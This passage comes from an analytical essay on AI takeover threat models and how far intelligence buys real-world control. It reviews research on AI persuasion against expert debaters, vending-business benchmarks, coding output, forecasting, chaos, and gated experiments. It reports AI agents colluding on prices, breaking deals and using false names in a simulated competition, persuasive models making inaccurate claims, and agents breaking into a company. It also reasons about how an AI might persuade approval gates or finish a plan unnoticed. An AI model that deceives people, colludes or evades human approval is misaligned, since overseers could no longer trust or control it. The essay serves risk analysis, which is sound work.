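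This curve is almost flat when plotted against computing power, but computing power is a resource, not a measure of intelligence. If a model's intelligence also rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, then persuasion rises steadily with intelligence, and the curve looks flat only because each gain in intelligence takes more computing power than the last. Chalmers raised this rescaling problem.

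Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. In a direct comparison, two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundred times more computing power. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to produce such gains themselves. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 drafts at every turn of the conversation. This raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points of persuasion to 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points, on average, to models that AI companies had already trained extensively.

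The more persuasive models tended to offer more information. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across all the experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between set-ups, and for 75% among the models that companies had trained.

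The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When told to use information, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

A larger question for risk arguments is whether AI models can outdo skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who chatted by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which. The first three experiments, on British political issues, gave these effects:

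| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Sixteen hours of paid work in all | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to argue with facts | About 12.9 |

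The human debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made over 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance. None of the 275 people had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI average.

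Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This resembles the chess results, in which extra thinking time was worth as much to strong players as a piece. It also makes it hard to tell how much of the AI's victory came from reasoning well and how much from typing fast. A debater with a team of researchers and typists might have matched it. But producing 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes takes knowledge as well as speed, and a system that ties with champion debaters at their own pace is already very persuasive.

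In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

### How long persuasion lasts and whom it reaches

The effects faded over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their later participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a result too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four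 and a half months.

The participants were also unusually easy to reach because they were paid to take part. The typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. If a campaign held such conversations with 1% of a country's voters, it would move average opinion in the country by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later. To have a larger effect, it would have to reach more people or reach the same people repeatedly, but most people don't want to discuss a topic like housing policy with a stranger for 15 minutes.

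In an election, both parties could use the same model, and its persuasive effects would then partly cancel out, as they do for the rivals who both double their skill. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the winners might be the companies that build the models, since they could decide which positions their models will argue for. These companies' control would come from owning the models, including the models' intelligence.

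Agreement is scored out of 100, so someone who starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points, however good the argument. Any curve of these scores must therefore flatten eventually. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly sympathetic.

### Running a shop

Business seems a better test of open-ended ability, because profits have no obvious maximum. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model can email suppliers, look up products and check its stock and money. A second program stands in for the worker who fills the machine and collects the cash.

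Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the account after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, with about $8,000. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The newer model therefore finished with about 60% more than its predecessor, but still only about an eighth of what a skilled person might make.

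Competition makes such numbers harder to interpret. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but part of that depended on how its rivals behaved, so it isn't comparable with the scores of models that had no competitors.

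A simple program can still beat most of these systems. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for each restocking visit, four of the five AI agents did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock. Such a program might only refill any machine that falls below ten cans. It has no general intelligence, but for a problem this regular, a good formula helps more than the ability to negotiate.

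Trials with real goods are rarer. In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in a San Francisco office for several weeks. According to IntuitionLabs, the shop lost money at first, partly because of a poorly judged discount scheme. Customers could talk to the model, and a model trained to be helpful is easy to persuade to give discounts.

A later trial comes closest to the ideal experiment. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes four runs of the marketplace. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The goods, owners and rules stayed the same, so the model was the main difference.

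The stronger model got better prices. As a seller, it earned $2.68 more per item, according to Enterprise DNA, based on 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs. At that rate, someone who sold ten items would have earned about $27 more, in a market where everyone had $100 to spend. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out, which is a reason to doubt that people would notice and correct a slow loss of control to better negotiators.

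The $2.68 came from the buyer, though, so this is a return in relative control. The trial also included only two models, too few to show whether the curve is flattening or steep.

### More code but not more users

Software is one of the few areas where researchers can follow an AI system's work from the task to its effect on the world. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier.

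The tools came in three generations, which can serve as a rough scale of capability. The earliest completed lines as the programmer typed. Later came agents that write code alongside the programmer, and then agents that carry out a whole task alone. Activity, measured in saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with the earliest tools, by 140% with agents working alongside, and by 180% once programmers used all three. But the gains shrank as the work got closer to a finished product:

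| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Proposals to add code to a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and publish the result. As a rough calculation, suppose that making a release consists of writing code and doing everything else, one after the other. If writing becomes 17.3 times as fast and releases rise only by a factor of 1.3, writing can have taken only about a quarter of the time to begin with. Even instant coding would then raise releases by no more than about a third. (AI tools also tend to write longer code than necessary, so the 17.3 probably exaggerates how much faster the writing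 got.)

The gains shrank further after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and Google's and Chrome's stores also had more new releases. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. User reviews didn't increase either, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

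People also have only so many hours to spend on their phones, so apps compete for users much as candidates compete for votes.

Demirer and colleagues left out software that companies write for their own use, which isn't downloaded from a store and may well have improved. They also found that the bottleneck moved toward human review. Agents that work alone increased proposals to add code by 72%, about twice the increase in saved changes, because they can prepare an entire proposal for a human to review. If later systems could also do the reviewing, more of the gain in coding might reach the finished product. In the present figures, people still do most of the reviewing, partly because their employers don't yet let AI systems do it.

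### Forecasting against skilled people

Anyone who wants to control events has to predict them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a forecasting test called ForecastBench on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

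As of October 2025, GPT-4 (released in 2023) scored about 0.131 and GPT-4.5 (early 2025) about 0.101, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, scored about 0.081. The models were improving by roughly 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would catch up around the end of 2026, give or take a year. In tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters was also clearly ahead of the best bots in the spring of 2025. These results predate the strongest models in the hacking and persuasion experiments, so the gap has probably narrowed.

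This looks like a steady gain, unlike the sudden change in the simulated network. It can't continue indefinitely, because no score can fall below zero, and chance events probably keep even the best possible forecaster's score well above zero.

### Why the shapes differ

As AI systems become more capable, they seem to cross a threshold in hacking, improve steadily in forecasting, and gain less and less in persuasion and software releases. These patterns differ partly because of what the researchers counted. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps than Opus 4.6, but it achieved three takeovers while Opus 4.6 achieved none. The AI's lead over human persuaders also looks larger when measured by the number of people who changed sides than by average opinion. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with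 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans.

The rest of the difference has more to do with whether the AI needs other people. An attacker on an undefended network needs nobody's cooperation, so a model that can finish the sequence gets the full benefit. A persuader needs listeners, and an app needs reviewers and users, so improvements in the AI are soon limited by something it doesn't supply. Rapid takeover would be most plausible through routes that, like hacking, need no one's cooperation, if any such route could get an AI that far. The flattening curves are evidence against rapid takeover, but weaker evidence against people gradually handing over control, since people could also hand over the reviewing, the publishing and the decisions.

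None of these curves isolates the effect of intelligence. The experimenters supplied a foothold in the network, a paid listener or a shop with stock. An AI system acting on its own would have to get these first, and the experiments don't test whether a more capable one would succeed. Tools and budgets also differ. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks but 100 million on its simulated network. The number of copies matters too, since the persuasion experiments could run as many conversations as they had participants, while each debater could hold only one at a time. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their number and access mattered as well as their capability.

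Training aimed at the task is the hardest of these to separate from intelligence. Companies make each new model more capable in general, but they also train it harder on programming and security, just as Leela's developers trained it specifically to play without its queen. The 2025 persuasion study is unusual in controlling for this in some of its models. Hackenburg and colleagues gave those models the same conversational training at every size, and each tenfold increase in computing power then added 1.8 points. They found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had trained in their own ways. AISI's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview has no such control. Takeovers also doubled between the two versions of Mythos Preview, and the results don't show whether the later version was more intelligent or had just been trained more on the task.

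## What could limit the returns to intelligence

People could remove some of the limits in the persuasion and software experiments by handing more of the work to AI. Other proposed limits would remain. Much of the future may be impossible to predict, people may already do some tasks nearly as well as possible, and running experiments and getting permission take time however fast an agent thinks.

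### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, question the assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited memory and computing power that must still obey the laws of physics, so no lesser mind can do anything it can't. The assumption comes partly from the mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 described an imaginary intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future.

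Heninger and Johnson answer with chaos theory. In a *chaotic* system, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially. As a simplified example, suppose that the error in a temperature forecast grows tenfold every five days, and that the forecast is worthless once the error reaches 10 degrees. If the starting measurements are accurate to 0.1 degrees, the error will be 1 degree after five days and 10 degrees after ten. For a starting error of *e* degrees, the forecast is useful for

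T = 5 × log₁₀(10/e) days.

| Starting error (degrees) | Useful forecast (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 25 |

Each tenfold gain in accuracy adds only five days. A forecast for a whole year would need a starting error of about 10⁻⁷² degrees.

Real weather forecasts also fail after about ten days. Beyond that, according to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Shorter forecasts seem to have improved steadily, and Heninger and Johnson suspect that exponentially more computing power has offset exponentially greater difficulty. The formula gives the same pattern. If accuracy improved tenfold every decade, forecasts would get five days longer each decade.

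So far, the returns diminish but have no limit, since each tenfold gain in accuracy adds another five days. Quantum mechanics imposes a limit by ruling out perfect measurements, which keeps *e* above zero. If *e* couldn't fall below 10⁻¹⁸ degrees, nobody could forecast more than 95 days ahead. The return to intelligence alone is even lower, because the extra days come from better thermometers. An agent that understood the atmosphere perfectly but had the same thermometers as everyone else could still forecast only ten days ahead.

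An agent can still predict some things about a chaotic system. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that a superintelligence might find patterns like this that people have missed. In some systems, though, even the averages drift unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson are particularly interested in the human brain. Single neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is an open question. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. One of their readers objected that ordinary human manipulators already do very well. I think the reader is right about short conversations,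 but long-term control is different. The AI models that out-persuaded champion debaters could respond to what the person had just said, so they didn't have to predict what anyone would say in the tenth minute. Another reader suggested that if a manipulator had to keep intervening to maintain its influence, a nature retreat would be enough to clear someone's mind of it.

### Acting without predicting

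Several other readers replied that control doesn't require much prediction. A roof keeps out rain whether or not anyone forecast it. Expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it with the flippers, rather than calculating a long series of bounces. An AI asked for a plan could likewise look for one that didn't depend on anything unpredictable.

Quick correction can replace prediction almost completely. Suppose the lean of a broom balanced on someone's palm doubles every quarter of a second. Without correction, a lean of 1 degree grows to 16 degrees within a second, and the broom soon falls. If the person brings the lean back to 1 degree every quarter of a second, it never exceeds 2 degrees. They can keep the broom up for an hour, even though they can't predict which way it will be leaning in ten seconds.

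One reader went further and argued that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push now can have a large effect later. This is true if the agent knows the system well enough to choose the right push. But other readers pointed out that the agent has to keep watching and pushing, because otherwise the system soon stops doing what the agent wanted. A much less intelligent opponent can also undo the pushes by reacting faster, or make some decisions at random so that nobody can anticipate them.

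Chaos therefore changes what an agent needs for control, but doesn't put a general cap on how much control is possible. Balancing a broom on your hand takes fast reactions and physical access to the broom much more than intelligence. An AI system that can keep observing and acting on the world could cope with a lot of unpredictability. A secret plan would be much less likely to work if it had to unfold correctly for years after the AI that made it was switched off.

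### A human chief executive with AI advisers

Barak and Edelman base their case against an AI takeover mainly on unpredictability. They expect the error of any forecast to grow with its time horizon, until the most sophisticated method does no better than a rule of thumb. In their view, extra reasoning ability helps most with questions that are neither very easy nor hopelessly hard, and they use this to explain the test scores of Swedish leaders.

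They also point out that a rogue AI would face people who had powerful AI tools of their own, rather than people as they are today. Barak and Edelman distinguish AI systems that pursue long-term goals from systems that only do short-term tasks, such as designing a bridge or writing a computer program, whose results people can judge as soon as the work is finished. They then imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

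An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand the reason and check later whether the firm's share rose. An AI chief executive would have a real advantage over a human with such an adviser only if it could find strategies that nobody could explain in this way. In chess, a program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible sequence of replies, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. A company's board would have to follow such a strategy without understanding it, perhaps for years, before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that strategies like this work in a world full of unpredictable people. They admit that an AI might have a superhuman instinct for business that it couldn't explain, but they see no evidence of one.

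Grace also thinks AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest tools. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the AI tools of late 2022. She expects agents to keep some advantage, because using a tool is less convenient than having the ability yourself. For example, someone good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, where nobody else bothers to calculate, but won't choose a better mortgage, because anyone will get out a calculator for a decision that large.

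This is a strong argument against comparing a future AI with people who have no AI. The argument about strategy is weaker, because long-term success doesn't require long-range plans. A firm can outgrow a rival of equal size without predicting anything beyond the next day. If its decisions gain it 0.1% on the rival every working day, it will be about 12 times as large as the rival after ten years.

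A human chief executive with AI advisers could get the same benefit, but only if she acted on their advice as quickly as an AI would. If she has time to consider it one day in five, her firm will grow to only about 1.6 times the size of the same rival. If she approves everything without reading it, AI is running her firm too. The outcome may depend less on who is better at strategy than on how much time human judgement takes. The time people needed to review code was also the bottleneck in the software data.

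Another objection, from one reader, is that Barak and Edelman's argument works only if there is no area in which deep strategy gives an AI a large advantage, since the AI needs only one. Their heuristic arguments don't establish that there are none.

Part of the essay is also out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has relied on it, on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He adds that performance may stop improving where no such check exists, which partly supports Barak and Edelman's view. A ten-year business strategy is hard to learn by trial and error, since each trial takes ten years. Failures also provide little information when a plan has many steps. If each step has a 10% chance of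 leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps to earn any reward.

### Headroom

An AI can be vastly better than people at a task only if there is enough room to improve on the best human performance. Grace guesses that there is a lot of this headroom in the areas that matter, but she considers it an open question and sorts tasks by how much headroom they seem to have.

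Some tasks have little headroom, meaning room to improve on human performance, because people already do them almost perfectly. A machine can't win more often than a careful person at tic-tac-toe, or solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably. People may also have gained most of the value a task offers. Grace suggests that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. If so, even an infinitely intelligent designer could make forks only about 5% better, whereas a product at 20% of its possible value could become five times as good. Other tasks have little headroom because they are so hard that everyone does badly, as with weather forecasts for next month.

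Grace expects more headroom where thinking time slows people down and finishing twice as fast is twice as good. She also expects more where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators, someone could have predicted that machines would be much faster at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads and there is no deep reason for a machine to share that limit. Similarly, Grace says she mostly uses her intuitions about water to think about the economy as a whole, and a mind with machinery built for economics might do much better.

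Competitive tasks often have a lot of headroom too, because being better than your opponent remains useful as long as the opponent keeps competing. Even a very small edge can decide the result. If a trader has a 52% chance of coming out ahead in each deal with a rival, the trader has about a 90% chance of winning more than half of 1,001 deals. A forecaster or negotiator close to the best possible performance might therefore consistently beat slightly worse rivals, even though none of them had much room to improve.

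But not every contest has headroom. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, however intelligent one of them is. Where there is headroom, both sides may use it, like the rivals who both doubled their skill. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with the courts deciding cases much as before. She also imagines much better advertisements, but shown to people who have learned to resist them.

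One of Heninger and Johnson's readers objected that they had confused two questions, whether AI could know everything and whether it could greatly surpass people. The reader imagined an AI that imitated ten trillion unusually smart people, each working at 100 times normal speed, with trillions of robot bodies among them. It couldn't predict next month's weather, but it would obviously be far more capable than humanity. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from chaos that AI could only slightly outperform people. But the imaginary AI's advantage comes from numbers, speed and robots, and none of its minds is more intelligent than the smartest people alive, so the example isn't evidence for steep returns to intelligence.

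### Waiting for experiments

Thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) presents a mathematical model based on this point. Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer, where a promising molecule takes days or weeks to make, weeks or months to test for toxicity, and years to test in patients. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Luuk also argues that Archimedes, however brilliant, could never have discovered relativity because he lacked the next two thousand years of mathematics and measurements.

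Luuk defines intelligence as skill at choosing hypotheses. Of two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent is the one whose hypotheses pass their tests more often. Luuk uses "control" to mean the set of actions that a system's permissions, tools and authority allow. Someone reading the paper's title could easily confuse this kind of access with control over what happens.

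The model combines intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and access (C), each on a scale from 0 to 1, into a measure of real-world impact:

IKC + KC + C.

The term IKC stands for new discoveries that a system puts to use, KC for following known procedures, and C for what a system can do with access alone. C appears in every term, so the sum equals C × (IK + K + 1), and doubling access always doubles impact. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases impact by half if knowledge is already perfect, and by less otherwise. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law. It isn't evidence that access matters more than intelligence, because that ranking follows from how Luuk wrote the formula.

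The part of the model about speed is more informative. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive, meaning that testing them would lead to progress. The agent's intelligence is a number *b* between 0 and 1. With probability *b* the agent picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random, which turns out to be productive with probability *r*. The chance that any given test leads to progress is therefore

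b + (1 − b)r.

If an agent succeeds in one test out of five, it will need five tests on average to make progress. All tests take equally long, so we can find how many times faster an agent with intelligence b₁ makes progress than one with intelligence b₂ by dividing their chances of success:

M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r).

Suppose b₁ is 0.9 and b₂ is 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the two agents' chances of success are 0.91 and 0.19, so the more intelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast. If half are productive, random guesses often succeed, and the more intelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If hardly any are productive, random guesses almost never succeed, and M approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which it can't exceed however difficult the search is.

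### Six simulated searches

Luuk then simulated agents exploring 100 hypotheses that depend on one another, so that an agent can test some of them only after confirming others. Most scenarios also include useless hypotheses that never lead anywhere. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses are behind gates, such as a requirement for official approval, which make a test take 20 times as long in the digital version and 5 times as long in the physical one. These are the average times, over 100 runs, that agents took to make every discovery open to them:

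| Scenario | Known at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time with b = 0.1 | Time with b = 0.9 | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
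| Physical with gates | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The first two scenarios differ only in the number of useless hypotheses. Adding them raised the more intelligent agent's speed advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, even though it took slightly longer than before, because the other agent wasted so much time. Luuk sees this as a dilemma for people who expect a very rapid takeover. Superior intelligence doesn't help much if the remaining problems are easy, and if they are hard, it helps a lot but the tests still take time. In the physical scenario, even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

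The dilemma doesn't apply to purely digital work, where a test may take a fraction of a second and nobody has to approve it. Luuk accepts this and recommends requiring a physical step, such as turning a key, before an AI system can do anything critical.

Luuk also concludes that gates slow down superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. In the digital scenario, gates multiplied the more intelligent agent's time by 4.9 and the less intelligent agent's by only 1.6. But they added 41 units of time for the more intelligent agent and 56 for the less intelligent one, and the more intelligent agent still finished in about a third of the time. Similarly, a one-hour border check doubles the length of a one-hour flight and adds only a tenth to a ten-hour drive, but flying is still faster.

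These figures give little support to another of Luuk's conclusions, that withholding knowledge slows agents down. The agent with b = 0.9 finished the digital scenario, where it knew 10% at the start, faster than either scenario where it knew 70%. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so this isn't a fair test. Luuk mentions a fairer comparison in which less initial knowledge did make agents slower, but doesn't give the numbers.

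### Where the cap comes from

The limit of 9 follows from the decision to represent intelligence as a probability, not from a discovery about intelligence. A probability can't exceed 1, so an agent that already picks a productive hypothesis at least 10% of the time can't become more than ten times as fast. A weaker starting point gives a higher limit. Luuk also tried agents with *b* = 0.0009. In the physical scenario, the agent with *b* = 0.9 was 82 times as fast as these agents, and the theoretical limit was 1,000. Nobody has measured *b* for a human scientist, so we can't use the model to estimate how much faster than people a superintelligence would be.

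Another assumption is that every agent eventually makes about the same number of discoveries. In the simulations, they all confirmed roughly 9 to 12 hypotheses per run, and intelligence affected only how long it took. The assumption may be reasonable for searching a fixed list of chemicals, but it seems wrong when the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, because an agent can't randomly pick an idea that nobody has had.

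The most important assumption in Luuk's model is that intelligence never shortens or replaces a test. Suppose an engineer has ten ideas about how to build a new engine, and the engine will run only if all ten are correct. If she is 99% sure of each, and they are independent, she can build the whole engine at once with about a 90% chance that it will run, so one test can replace ten. If she is only 50% sure of each, the chance is about 0.1%, and she will have to test them separately. Better judgement therefore reduces the number of tests she needs, which can't happen in the model.

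A prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes, while finding a single protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. But earlier experiments made AlphaFold possible, because it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out.

Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest commitment and replies that scientists have to test new methods too. That is true, but they only have to test each method once. A research programme that needs 100 tests of 100 days each, one after another, will take 10,000 days. If someone first spends 500 days developing and checking a method that cuts each test to one day, the whole programme will take 600 days. Luuk acknowledges that later tests could become much faster in this way and that the simulation leaves this out.

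The simulation also doesn't let anyone use intelligence to get past the gates, whether by persuading an official, finding a way round the rules or applying for ten permits on the same day. Luuk argues that requiring several people to approve an action independently protects against manipulation. If an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of three officials, it has only a 2.7% chance of persuading all three. With a 90% chance each, it would succeed 73% of the time. Requiring several approvals is therefore poor protection against an extremely persuasive AI, unless the officials can check the facts for themselves. Luuk also mentions commercial pressure to remove gates because they slow work down, and if they were removed, the AI wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

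Part of the argument still holds. Finding out whether a drug is safe to take for ten years may require a ten-year trial, and a theory good enough to replace that trial would itself need evidence. The model gives good reason to doubt that an AI could invent several generations of new physical technology within days, but much less reason to doubt that it could do a great deal of damage with existing technology and a network connection.

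### Too little to learn from

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more broadly that extra reasoning has diminishing returns because there isn't enough reliable information to reason about. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system can predict who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has data on people's changing feelings and circumstances. Heylighen also thinks AI systems have used up their easiest source of knowledge, the text in which people have recorded their experience over millennia. AI companies have already trained their systems on most of it, so training on it again will add less and less.

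Heylighen also applies this to self-improvement. An AI that rewrites its own program may become more efficient, but it won't learn anything about the outside world by doing so. It needs instruments, robots and people for that. He therefore expects people and AI systems to work together in a network, and doubts that any AI could achieve as much alone.

These are plausible mechanisms, but Heylighen doesn't measure how quickly the returns fall. He also concedes that more computing power greatly improves performance at proving theorems, writing code and playing chess. Coding is closely related to hacking, so his concession applies to one of the most likely ways an AI would gain control without anyone's cooperation. As evidence of a limit, he cites initial indications from a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions.

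An agent doesn't need the best possible plan to defeat people whose plans aren't the best possible either. One of Heylighen's arguments is that an AI could never remove every obstacle to its plans, because the possible obstacles and responses are too numerous for any physical computer to examine. The same reasoning applies to chess, which has more possible games than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet chess programs beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of them.

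### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Total gains can grow without limit even when each gain is smaller than the last, though critics of the steep view often infer a limit from shrinking gains. The invented flattening curve, with gains of 10, 5, 3.3 and so on, eventually passes any number, while the capped curve never reaches 20. Ord uses gains that shrink like the flattening curve's as an example of growth without bound.

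But the difference may matter little in practice. On the flattening curve, an agent needs 12,367 units of intelligence to reach 100 units of control, compared with 10 on the steady curve. To reach 200, it needs about 272 million. Control has no limit on the flattening curve, but an agent with a thousand units of intelligence has only about seven and a half times as much control as an agent with one.

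Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Some are limits on what intelligence can do. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. Most of the others are limits on how intelligent a system can become, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and a shortage of training data. A ceiling on intelligence would stop an agent partway along the returns curve, even if the curve had not begun to flatten there.

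Ord also describes a limit on speed. Each generation of AI needs some time to produce the next, and he thinks it very unlikely that this time can shrink to almost nothing. If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes a month, capability will roughly triple in a year. If each takes a week, capability will grow about 140-fold. A minimum generation time would therefore slow growth without stopping it, which would give people more time to respond.

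Whether a curve seems to have a ceiling can also depend on the scale, as Ord points out. Suppose an AI system's success rate at some task rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%. The rate is approaching a ceiling of 100%, and the second gain is a tenth of the first. But the average number of attempts per failure grows tenfold each time, from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. A ceiling in one measure of performance is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on control. If one failure would expose an AI's plan, increasing its reliability per step from 99% to 99.99% raises its chance of completing 100 steps unnoticed from 37% to 99%.

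A ceiling would also have to be fairly close to the human level to protect people. Ord notes that growth might stop only when capability was many orders of magnitude above where it started. Physics limits how fast anything can travel, for example, but that limit is about a million times the speed of an airliner, so it has no practical effect on how fast airliners fly.

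## What a numerical estimate would have to assume

A ceiling on the returns to intelligence protects people only if it is low compared with their lead in resources, so an estimate has to combine intelligence and resources in one formula. In *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, TruePath expected this to require "a number of substantial assumptions". A very simple model can show what those assumptions are and which matter most. The numbers in it are illustrative, not estimates.

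### A contest with unequal resources

Economists use *contest functions* to describe lawsuits, elections, wars and other struggles in which each side's chance of winning depends on what both sides put in. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that its result can mean either the chance of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize that a side gets. He also mentions that one side may use its resources more effectively than the other. With that adjustment, an agent's chance of beating its rivals is

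p = (E × R)^m / ((E × R)^m + S^m).

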